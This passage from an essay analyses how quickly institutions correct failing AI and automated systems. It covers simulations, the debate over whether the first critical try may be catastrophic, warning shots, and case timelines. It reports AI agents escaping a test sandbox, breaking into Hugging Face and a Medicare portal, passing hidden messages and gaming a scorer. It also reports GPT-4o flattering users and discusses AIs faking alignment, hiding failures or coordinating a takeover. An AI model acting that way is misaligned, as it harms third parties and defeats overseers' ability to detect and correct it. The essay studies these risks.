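He then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each condition. There were three types of agent. Fixed-policy agents chose their actions at random with unchanging odds. Reactive agents followed a simple threshold rule with no memory, and became more radical as soon as the alarm was low. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each action had paid. The table gives the share of runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway":

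| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run is called "runaway" if radical agents exceeded 40% of the population at some point in its second half. In all these runs, their average share over that period stayed at or below 30%, so the term describes a large but bounded oscillation. The model has no point of no return. If it had one at 35%, an oscillation that peaked above 40% would cross it even though the average stayed below it.

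Reactive agents did badly because they exploited every quiet spell, and the punishment arrived after conditions had changed. Learning agents remembered earlier punishments and were slower to exploit quiet spells. Itkin concludes that quick reactions to old signals cause the instability, and that learning partly protects against it. The zero for fixed-policy agents is less encouraging than it looks, because those agents ignored punishment altogether, so an institution facing them would have a stable problem that it could not correct.

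The ranking of the three types stayed the same when Itkin used a denser network or moved the 40% threshold, but the percentages changed considerably. With a threshold of 50%, runaway among reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps fell to 64%. A step in the simulation doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, so the results cannot show whether a delay of eight months is dangerous. The learning agents were also very simple and could distinguish only 36 situations. A current AI model that can reason about when a penalty is likely may behave quite differently.

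Itkin recommends gradual responses over sharp ones, and his simulation supports this. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runs that ended in runaway rose from 16% at the lowest sharpness to 64% at the highest. But radical behaviour in his model has no tendency to grow once benefit and penalty balance, so a gentle enough correction can always work. When divergence compounds, a correction can be too gentle, because it must at least outpace the growth. As the delay increases, the range of correction strengths that work narrows, and at a delay of 1/a none do.

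### Late and mistaken at the same time

Institutions often act on wrong information as well as old information. In a companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), the regulator moderates online content using a classifier that makes mistakes. Itkin tested seven delays with four patterns of error, in 1,400 runs, and found that the effects of delay and error added together. He had expected each to make the other worse.

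Runaway depended only on the delay. It occurred in 6% of runs at delays of up to four steps, 16% at six and 30% at eight, whether the classifier was perfect or poor. Classification errors caused a different kind of damage. They suppressed useful posts and spared dangerous ones from the few users who connect separate communities. At every delay, a classifier prone to false alarms roughly doubled both Itkin's measure of this damage and the burden of enforcement. A regulator would therefore need to act early enough to avoid causing oscillations and classify posts accurately enough to avoid punishing the wrong people.

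Itkin's test found no interaction between delay and errors, but it could not show that none exists. The result may also be partly due to the model's design, in which delay affects the general alarm and errors affect who gets punished. In the simple race, delay and errors can easily combine. If people have learned from false alarms to wait for stronger evidence, like the sceptical auditors in Christiano's story, errors lengthen the response time.

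The classifier's mistakes were also hard to detect from the total usefulness of the content, a natural metric for a platform, which stayed between 2.211 and 2.216 under all four patterns of error. Someone who watched only that figure would have had no reason to start correcting anything. Even a short delay can make moderation ineffective. Itkin cites a 2025 model by Truong and colleagues in which moderation had almost no effect once takedowns took longer than about two weeks.

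### The missing growth rate

The four-month doubling time in these examples comes from a trend in AI capability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete reliably doubles about every four months. Nobody appears to have measured g for a metric divergence, and it could be much lower. In the earlier example of a search with heavy-tailed errors, the largest error doubled every 15 months. At that rate, six doublings would take seven and a half years.

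Fast capability growth and slow institutions do not prove that a gap is widening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards might fail, compares the time between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. Even if the response takes longer, existing restrictions may already cover the change, or developers can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Postponement can stop the gap from growing while people catch up, but it doesn't stop the point of no return from falling if it already is.

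Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that AI capability and people's capacity to control it have no agreed scale, so subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful number. The window formula partly avoids this problem because it compares a divergence only with itself. If someone squared every measurement, X would be 4,096 times d instead of 64 times, but the doubling time would drop from four months to two, so the window would still be 24 months. People still need some consistent measure. They can count unsolved complaints, but it is much less clear how they would tell that citizens' influence over their government had halved.

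Even with a good scale, g is hard to estimate from a few readings. Suppose one audit finds a gap of 10 points and another finds 14 points six months later. The implied doubling time is about 12 months, but if each audit could be off by 10% either way, the true doubling time could be anywhere from about 8 months to 31. More audits would narrow the range, but they take time. If the gap were doubling every four months, waiting six months for the second audit would use up a quarter of a 24-month window, and the gap would nearly triple in the meantime.

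## Could the first clear signal be the catastrophe itself?

The formulas for the correction window assume that people can measure a divergence while it grows. Some writers on AI risk describe a worse case, in which every measurement looks fine until correction has become impossible. Their argument has four steps:

- A system becomes dangerous only above some threshold, either in what it can do or in how much people depend on it.
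- Below that threshold it behaves acceptably, or fails only in ways that people can repair.
- Above the threshold, a failure does so much harm that people lose the means of correcting it.
- People therefore cannot learn to handle the dangerous kind of failure by trial and error, because the first one ends the trials.

A divergence of this kind might be detectable for years without breaking anything or prompting complaints, so all the corrective feedback would arrive at the end.

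### A threshold of dependence or of capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people have to foresee, and pay to prevent, any danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People learned to live with epidemics, dangerous animals and industrial accidents by suffering many of them and adjusting, but nobody can adjust after extinction. Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but they could not safely have found that out by detonating the bomb.

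Bostrom allowed that milder versions of a danger can help people assess it, as when small meteor impacts let them estimate how often a species-destroying one will happen. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. Much of the later dispute about AI concerns whether its small failures resemble a catastrophic one closely enough to provide similar evidence.

Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* applies the argument to a society that depends on AI. Training keeps whatever systems perform well, including any that perform well only to gain influence. If people gave more responsibility to the systems that seemed nicest, they would only make seeming nice the best way to gain influence, while handing over more of their work. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects people to automate even the work of understanding a field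 and applying AI to it.

Society would eventually be unable to recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together from a shared cause and none can stand in for the others. He thinks such a failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. For example, a storm might cut off a city whose telephone company, power company and ambulance service all run on the same AI model, which has never dealt with a storm this bad. In an ordinary week, each service could cover for a fault in another. During the storm, each system receives strange requests from the others and responds badly, which makes the requests even stranger.

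Christiano's scenario would be harder to recover from than an ordinary disaster because people would still face many capable, influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. Smaller failures would come first, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he warns that if people handle these well, they may get no medium-sized warnings. The catastrophe could also come without visible destruction, when military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens.

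Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the threshold by the AI's abilities instead. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from an error that kills them. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

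Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear late, including AIs that deliberately look more aligned than they are to deceive their developers. If this deception emerges about as early as the average problem, around half of all the problems will first appear after systems have begun to deceive people. Other problems may appear only when a system has a real opportunity to misbehave. For example, nobody can observe what a system does with a clear chance to replace its programmers until it has one.

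People have more control over how much they depend on AI than over how capable it is. A telephone company can keep trained staff and practise working without its AI, although Christiano thinks doing this across a whole society might be very expensive. Keeping those staff would do little to protect people from a system that could kill everyone.

### What are 99 smaller failures worth?

A common reply is that small failures greatly outnumber large ones, so many small ones should come first. The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, which disputes this argument, describes a version in which weak models try and fail many times before any model is very capable.

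Suppose that one serious failure in 100 is catastrophic and that failures are independent. On average, 99 lesser failures would come before the first catastrophe. But the first serious failure would still have a 1% chance of being catastrophic. The chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10% within the first ten serious failures and about 50% within the first 69.

Lesser failures also help only if people learn from them. If people learn nothing and the chance that the next failure is catastrophic stays at 1%, a catastrophe will eventually happen. But if people learn enough from each lesser failure to cut that chance by 5%, from 1% to 0.95% and so on, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is only about 18%.

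The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI. Developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well this works depends on how far the layers fail for separate reasons. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails in 10% of dangerous situations, and a catastrophe happens only if all three fail. The table compares independent safeguards with safeguards that share a flaw, such as a blind spot in the model they all use, which disables all three at once in 1% of situations.

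| Safeguards that fail | Independent safeguards | Safeguards with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| Two | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The shared flaw makes a catastrophe about 11 times as likely but slightly reduces the number of lesser failures. On average, there are 27 near misses, in which two safeguards fail, for every catastrophe when the safeguards are independent, but only two when they share the flaw. After 50 dangerous situations, people with either kind of safeguards would probably have seen one near miss and about a dozen failures of a single safeguard, so they could learn almost nothing from their records about which kind they had.

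Concealment raises the chance that the first failure people see is a catastrophe. Suppose again that one serious failure in 100 is catastrophic. If systems hide none of the lesser failures, the chance is 1%. It rises to 9% if they hide 90% of them, and to 50% if they hide 99%. Repairs can increase the hidden share when systems learn from them what to hide.

The stakes may also rise. A hundred failures without a catastrophe are reasonable evidence that no more than about three in 100 failures are catastrophic, but only for systems like the ones that failed, used in similar ways. If people then connect the same systems to power stations and hospitals, the share might jump to one in five. On average, only four more lesser failures would then occur before the first catastrophe, and people would be less inclined to worry about those four because none of the earlier hundred was catastrophic.

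### Do the earlier failures teach enough?

Asking how a catastrophe would come about is a better reply than counting failures. Christiano's hope that a weaker AI would notice the early stages of tampering with a sensor is one such reply. If a plan has five early stages and the weaker AI has an independent 30% chance of recognising each, it has an 83% chance of catching the plan before it is complete.

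In the same exchange, Carl Shulman quoted some of Christiano's earlier examples of plans that are extremely hard to detect. An AI might cooperate with an outside attacker who tampers with the sensor, or set up a copy of itself on another server to arrange the attack. If each stage of such a plan has a 5% chance of giving it away, the chance of catching it falls to 23%. Christiano's essay gives a reason to expect detection to fail eventually: people can suppress an influence-seeking system only while the suppressor understands more than the system does.

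Yudkowsky's critics argue more broadly that people can learn from early failures. In a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that people have only one critical try and the claim that earlier experiments teach them nothing about alignment. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), places the first critical try at the first point when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He says developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over before then, and learn from that. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Two months before the landing, for example, the Apollo 10 crew flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface.

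Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), answers that people will certainly learn something from earlier systems, but perhaps not enough. He compares the problem to NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but the probe went silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines for 11 months and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced 11 months of weightlessness.

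Yudkowsky's other space example shows how an error can remove the means of correcting it. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had been on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. A commenter objected that more careful work on Earth could have prevented the mistake. That seems correct, but it supports Yudkowsky's view that some things must be right beforehand even when there is a way to send repairs.

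These examples show that rehearsal sometimes fails, but not how often. It can also succeed, as when Viking 1 landed safely on the United States' first attempt to land on Mars. AI raises a further worry because, unlike a spacecraft, it might behave better when engineers are testing it. Yudkowsky notes that lending a person ten dollars doesn't show whether he is safe with a billion, since he can work out when stealing is worthwhile. An AI that behaves well only while it is weak would likewise pass every rehearsal.

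The two sides disagree mainly about how much of what people learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, which neither has measured. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. *AGI Ruin* accepts that this helps if developers predict every problem that matters, produce each one in a weaker system and find solutions that carry over to stronger ones. Missing one lethal problem could make the exercise fail, although each problem solved this way would still reduce the danger.

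Success on the first critical try would not rule out a later catastrophe either, because more powerful systems would follow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay observed that the chance of catastrophe has to shrink quickly from one system to the next. Suppose the chance is 10% divided by n for the nth system, so 10% for the first, 5% for the second and 1% for the tenth. After 1,000 systems, the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is 53%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as more are built. If the chance instead falls with the square of n, to 2.5% for the second system and 0.1% for the tenth, the total never exceeds about 16%.

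### Would powerful systems risk a collapse?

In the 2019 comments on Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other and strengthen the safeguards. He compared a correlated failure to every world leader launching a coup at once. People might not be able to recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and make a deal that still binds them afterwards.

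Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that causing a catastrophe might eventually become a faster or surer way to gain influence than following the rules. Systems might expect people to take back control if they waited, or expect to seize people's property in the confusion. He also doubted that they would need to coordinate closely, since many military commanders in China's warlord era took power without strong agreements among them. Ngo thought this depended on how powerful each system was. Coordinating against the remaining systems seemed difficult to him if each had the power of a company, and fairly easy if each had the power of a country. A year later, he was more doubtful of the scenario, partly because the essay did not explain what would make a shock irrecoverable.

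A reviewer of the essay, niplav, pointed out that systems planning to turn on people would have an incentive to act early, before a rival did. Early attempts are more likely to fail and alert people, so competition between such systems might produce the warnings Christiano fears won't come.

Ngo's objection is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would cause a collapse on purpose, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would cause one by accident. If three banks use the same flawed model to detect fraud, they will fail together when it fails, even though all three want it to work.

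### What makes a smaller failure a usable warning?

A lesser failure helps only if people notice it, trace it to the right cause and fix more than that one fault. If each of these steps happens half the time, independently of the others, about 12 of the 99 lesser failures in the earlier calculation would lead to a useful correction. If each happens one time in five, the expected number would be less than one.

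According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since November 2020, including 279 added in 2025 before the report appeared. But these records do little good unless someone with power reads them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay, says that even most people in AI policy missed a 2026 report of a ransomware attacker that apparently ran on AI from start to finish. In a 2026 interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, the researchers behind a new framework for monitoring loss of control describe it as a way to track warning signs and report them to policymakers before the point of no return.

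A warning can also look too weak to matter. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares an early attempt by a weak AI to a small child's death threat, which adults find funny. People can also draw the wrong lesson from even a terrible event. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might conclude that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to build a better AI for pandemic defence as fast as possible. They would have a point about the terrorist but would still have learned nothing about controlling a superintelligence.

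People can see a fault, know where it is and still treat it as a sign of safety, as NASA did with the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not meant hot gas to reach them. From the second flight, in 1981, engineers found rings that gas had partly eroded. The shuttles still returned safely, and NASA came to accept the erosion. When gas eroded one ring a third of the way through, officials claimed a safety factor of three, because in tests a ring failed only when cut three times as deep. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, since the beam should not have cracked at all.

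A joint failed on the 25th shuttle flight, in January 1986, killing Challenger's crew of seven. The 24 safe flights before it had been weak evidence of safety. Even if one flight in 25 were fatal on average, 24 flights in a row would all succeed 38% of the time.

NASA redesigned the joints and resumed flights in 1988, but it did not change how it judged near misses. Insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle, and managers again took each safe return as a reason not to worry. In 2003, a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more people died.

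*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, proposes a remedy for this habit. Each week, a council of AI companies and US security officials would examine recent incidents and near misses, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what they should do if it were true. That would have been a useful question to ask about an eroded O-ring. It would also produce false alarms, and people start to ignore warnings after too many of those. The proposal partly guards against this by requiring the council to set out the evidence for and against each scenario.

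People also need a response ready when the warning comes. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* observes that a crisis briefly makes new policy possible, and that policymakers often choose whatever proposal is already written and looks easy. After an incident, governments may also prepare to withstand the next one instead of preventing it, especially if the incident seems to show that they need more AI.

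Some campaigners privately hope for a disaster large enough to force a change. *Warning shots* (2026) calls this hope grim and unnecessary, since concern has grown very fast this year and less harmful events, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, also draw attention to the problem. But concern alone does not remove a flaw shared by several systems. If a company finds one agent tampering with its own logs, it can retrain that agent and announce a repair. To reduce the risk of a correlated failure, it would also have to check every other system built on the same model, and be willing to switch them off while it did so.

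## How long has correction taken in practice?

At the telephone company, complaints reached the shops in month 3, the managers noticed in month 6 and the new desk opened in month 11. Those dates were made up, but official and company reports give real ones for several failures of automated systems. The table compares six of them on the same clock, which has five stages:

- onset, when the system starts to go wrong;
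- first outside signal, when someone outside the organisation that runs it sees a problem;
- recognition, when someone with the authority to change the system accepts that it is at fault;
- effective stop, when it causes no new harm of that kind;
- repair, when people start to undo the damage or remove the cause.

| Case | Onset | First outside signal | Recognition | Effective stop | Repair | Onset to stop |
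|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | Same morning | Same morning | About 10:15 a.m. | Outside review, from October 2013 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | 29 April | New launch tests, from May 2025 | 5 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | 20 July | 20 July | Security changes, from July 2026 | 9 days |
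| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | None | 12 August (OpenAI), 15 September (agency) | 15 September | Review of the rules, November 2026 | 88 days |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2016 | September 2019 | 19 November 2019 | Refunds, from 2020 | 4 years 4 months |
| Post Office Horizon | 1999 | 2000 | December 2019 | About 2015 | Convictions overturned, mostly 2021 and 2024 | About 16 years |

The clock leaves out what insiders knew, and in most of these cases somebody inside had a warning earlier still.

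### A chatbot that flattered its users

The case that best fits metric divergence is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI made several changes to its training at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

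The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported outright delusions.

OpenAI's tests had not caught this, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the evaluations and user tests, a decision it later called wrong.

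The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users had the old version by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

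Several things made this correction easy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could check a complaint by typing in a bad idea and reading the reply. OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it without anyone's permission.

The rollback removed a sudden jump in sycophancy, but probably not all of it, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. If flattery had increased by the same amount over two years, users would have had no clear before and after to compare, and OpenAI would have had no obvious version to restore. The five days are therefore good evidence of how long it takes to correct an abrupt divergence, but much weaker evidence for a gradual one.

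OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and Christiano worried that a system could learn to satisfy slow checks too. A rollback also could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responds to a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

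### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In the two incidents from 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation, and the access itself caused the harm. A metric can drift away from its goal for years without any such event, so these cases mainly show how quickly an AI company and its victims notice that something is wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no open access to the internet. Some agents escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week but still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

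On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, told Hugging Face, and blocked the evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company stopped all training of the main model involved on 25 July. Wider training pauses followed later in the summer.

OpenAI did not interrupt the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The stop on 20 July, nine days after onset, could only prevent further attacks.

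OpenAI also had much earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents were passing notes to each other, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a software service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used.

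However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages. The response took almost eight weeks from the sighting in May. The repair in early July dealt with the faults behind the crash but not with the agents' habit of working around their limits, much like the repairs in Christiano's story.

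That habit connects the incident to metric divergence. The score was meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws, but no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing answers, whereas OpenAI's report gives more emphasis to the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

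OpenAI then reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that produced the model. In some cases the cheating had earned a reward, which made more of it likely. This was a metric divergence, and it developed more slowly than the break-in. OpenAI already held the records that showed it, but measured it only after another company had suffered the consequences. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches an incident once the details are known.

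Hugging Face had a different delay. It first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked its requests. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The Medicare incident was quieter. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. Nobody noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what followed, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

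- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- On 11 September, about 36 hours later, staff saw the email.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

The agency closed the portal 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The agency acted five days after the email arrived, so closing the portal immediately would have shortened the total by only 6%.

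Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29 days by saying the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to share partial information early. Organisations often face this trade-off, because waiting for certainty avoids false alarms but delays when the people at risk can start to protect themselves.

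The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that a government review in November made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines.

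According to the public accounts, the agent was looking for answers, but they don't explain how OpenAI scored it, so the case is weak evidence about metric divergence. It is better evidence of how long a response can take when no victim knows they have a reason to complain.

### When the figures outweighed the complaints

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Post Office Horizon system used conventional software that did not learn, so the software was not optimizing a metric. In both cases, an institution trusted its system's figures over the people who disputed them.

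Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered the whole year. The scheme divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her income for the year would be $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. The scheme would count $500 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits, $6,500 in total, and send her a demand for repayment.

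She could disprove the debt by finding payslips that might be several years old. If she did not reply, the average still applied. The telephone company's AI system similarly closed a complaint because the customer had not answered. The government counted the debts as savings, so the metric improved whether or not people owed the money.

The July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the delays. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but officials began to use it in July 2015 and moved the process online in September 2016. By the end of that year, the media were widely reporting complaints. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, other people with the same problem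 could not learn from it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the Commission found that officials had misled him.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that debts based only on averaging had no legal basis. The government stopped raising them on 19 November. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. The Commission found that the scheme had cost the government more than it saved, so even the measured savings were not real.

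IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that Services Australia had not fully carried out the Commission's recommendations on data matching. The agency dealt with only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, so the five days it took on the Medicare portal were fast by its standards.

In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that calculated how much money each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the sub-postmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference. Faults in the software made it show shortfalls that did not exist, and sub-postmasters were reporting these by 2000. The Post Office often treated the sub-postmasters as dishonest or careless, and it prosecuted hundreds of them.

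In July 2013, investigators hired by the Post Office reported faults in its Horizon software that had affected dozens of branches. A barrister also advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Prosecutions based on Horizon had ended by about 2015, but the Post Office kept defending the system until a High Court judge ruled against it in December 2019. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

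The Post Office stopped prosecuting people four years before the error was recognised. It could stop without admitting that the earlier prosecutions had been wrong, so those convictions stood. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. The inquiry heard evidence that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal, a harm that later correction could not undo.

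### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013 describes how a faulty software installation nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. In late July 2012, staff were supposed to install new trading software on eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders switched on the old function.

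The old function was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the function kept trading after an order was full. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too, which increased the losses.

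Knight's failure came from an ordinary installation mistake, and nobody was optimising a metric, but it shows that a fast response can still be too slow. Knight stopped its system faster than any other organisation in the table, yet it needed a $400 million rescue from investors within a week and merged with a rival within a year. To stay independent, it would have had to stop the system in less than 45 minutes.

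### What separates days from years?

Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. Robodebt and Horizon took money from welfare recipients and sub-postmasters, which made the operators' accounts look better. But an operator may act quickly even when its users suffer most of the harm, as OpenAI did when it responded to GPT-4o's flattery within days. Those users could complain in public and move to a rival chatbot. A person on benefits cannot choose another welfare agency, and a sub-postmaster who left could lose both an income and the money invested in the branch.

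Whether an organization gained from the metric did not determine how long correction took, either. OpenAI wanted users to like its model and launched the update partly because they liked it. In Robodebt, the gain was harder to give up because the government had already budgeted for the expected savings, and officials who admitted the fault would have had to explain the shortfall. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud also took years to correct.

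The time needed to roll a system back sets the shortest possible response time, but an institution may take far longer to act. The Australian government could have stopped averaging in 2017 as easily as it did in 2019, because it only had to stop sending the demands. Knight tried a rollback, but it made the problem worse because the older software contained the fault.

The biggest difference may be whether anyone can check a complaint without relying on the system it is about. A screenshot was often enough to check a complaint about GPT-4o, but a sub-postmaster needed technical records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. From 2000, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

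The system's errors also made the complaints harder to believe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 branches have a thief, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at 300 more. A manager who trusts the software sees 400 thieves. All 400 deny it, and the 300 honest denials sound like the 100 dishonest ones. If the software gets worse and wrongly accuses another 300, the manager sees theft increasing and may well decide to be stricter. Sub-postmasters had a much better chance once 555 of them sued together, because a judge could then see the pattern and order the Post Office to hand over its records.

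Six cases are too few to separate these causes, since the slow ones had several of them at once. The Medicare breach is at least consistent with complaints being important. It was the only one of the three AI cases in which nobody outside reported a problem, and it took the longest to correct, even though the flaw was easy to fix and the operator had no savings to protect.

For the same reason, the five days it took to correct GPT-4o may not carry over to other uses of AI. Suppose developers rewarded an AI system that assessed benefit claims for finding fraud. The reward could encourage behavior they didn't want, as it did with GPT-4o, and complaints could fail to correct it, as they did with Robodebt. The people it wrongly accused could not switch to another benefits system, and anyone who denied the fraud would already be marked as dishonest.

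### The cases nobody can list

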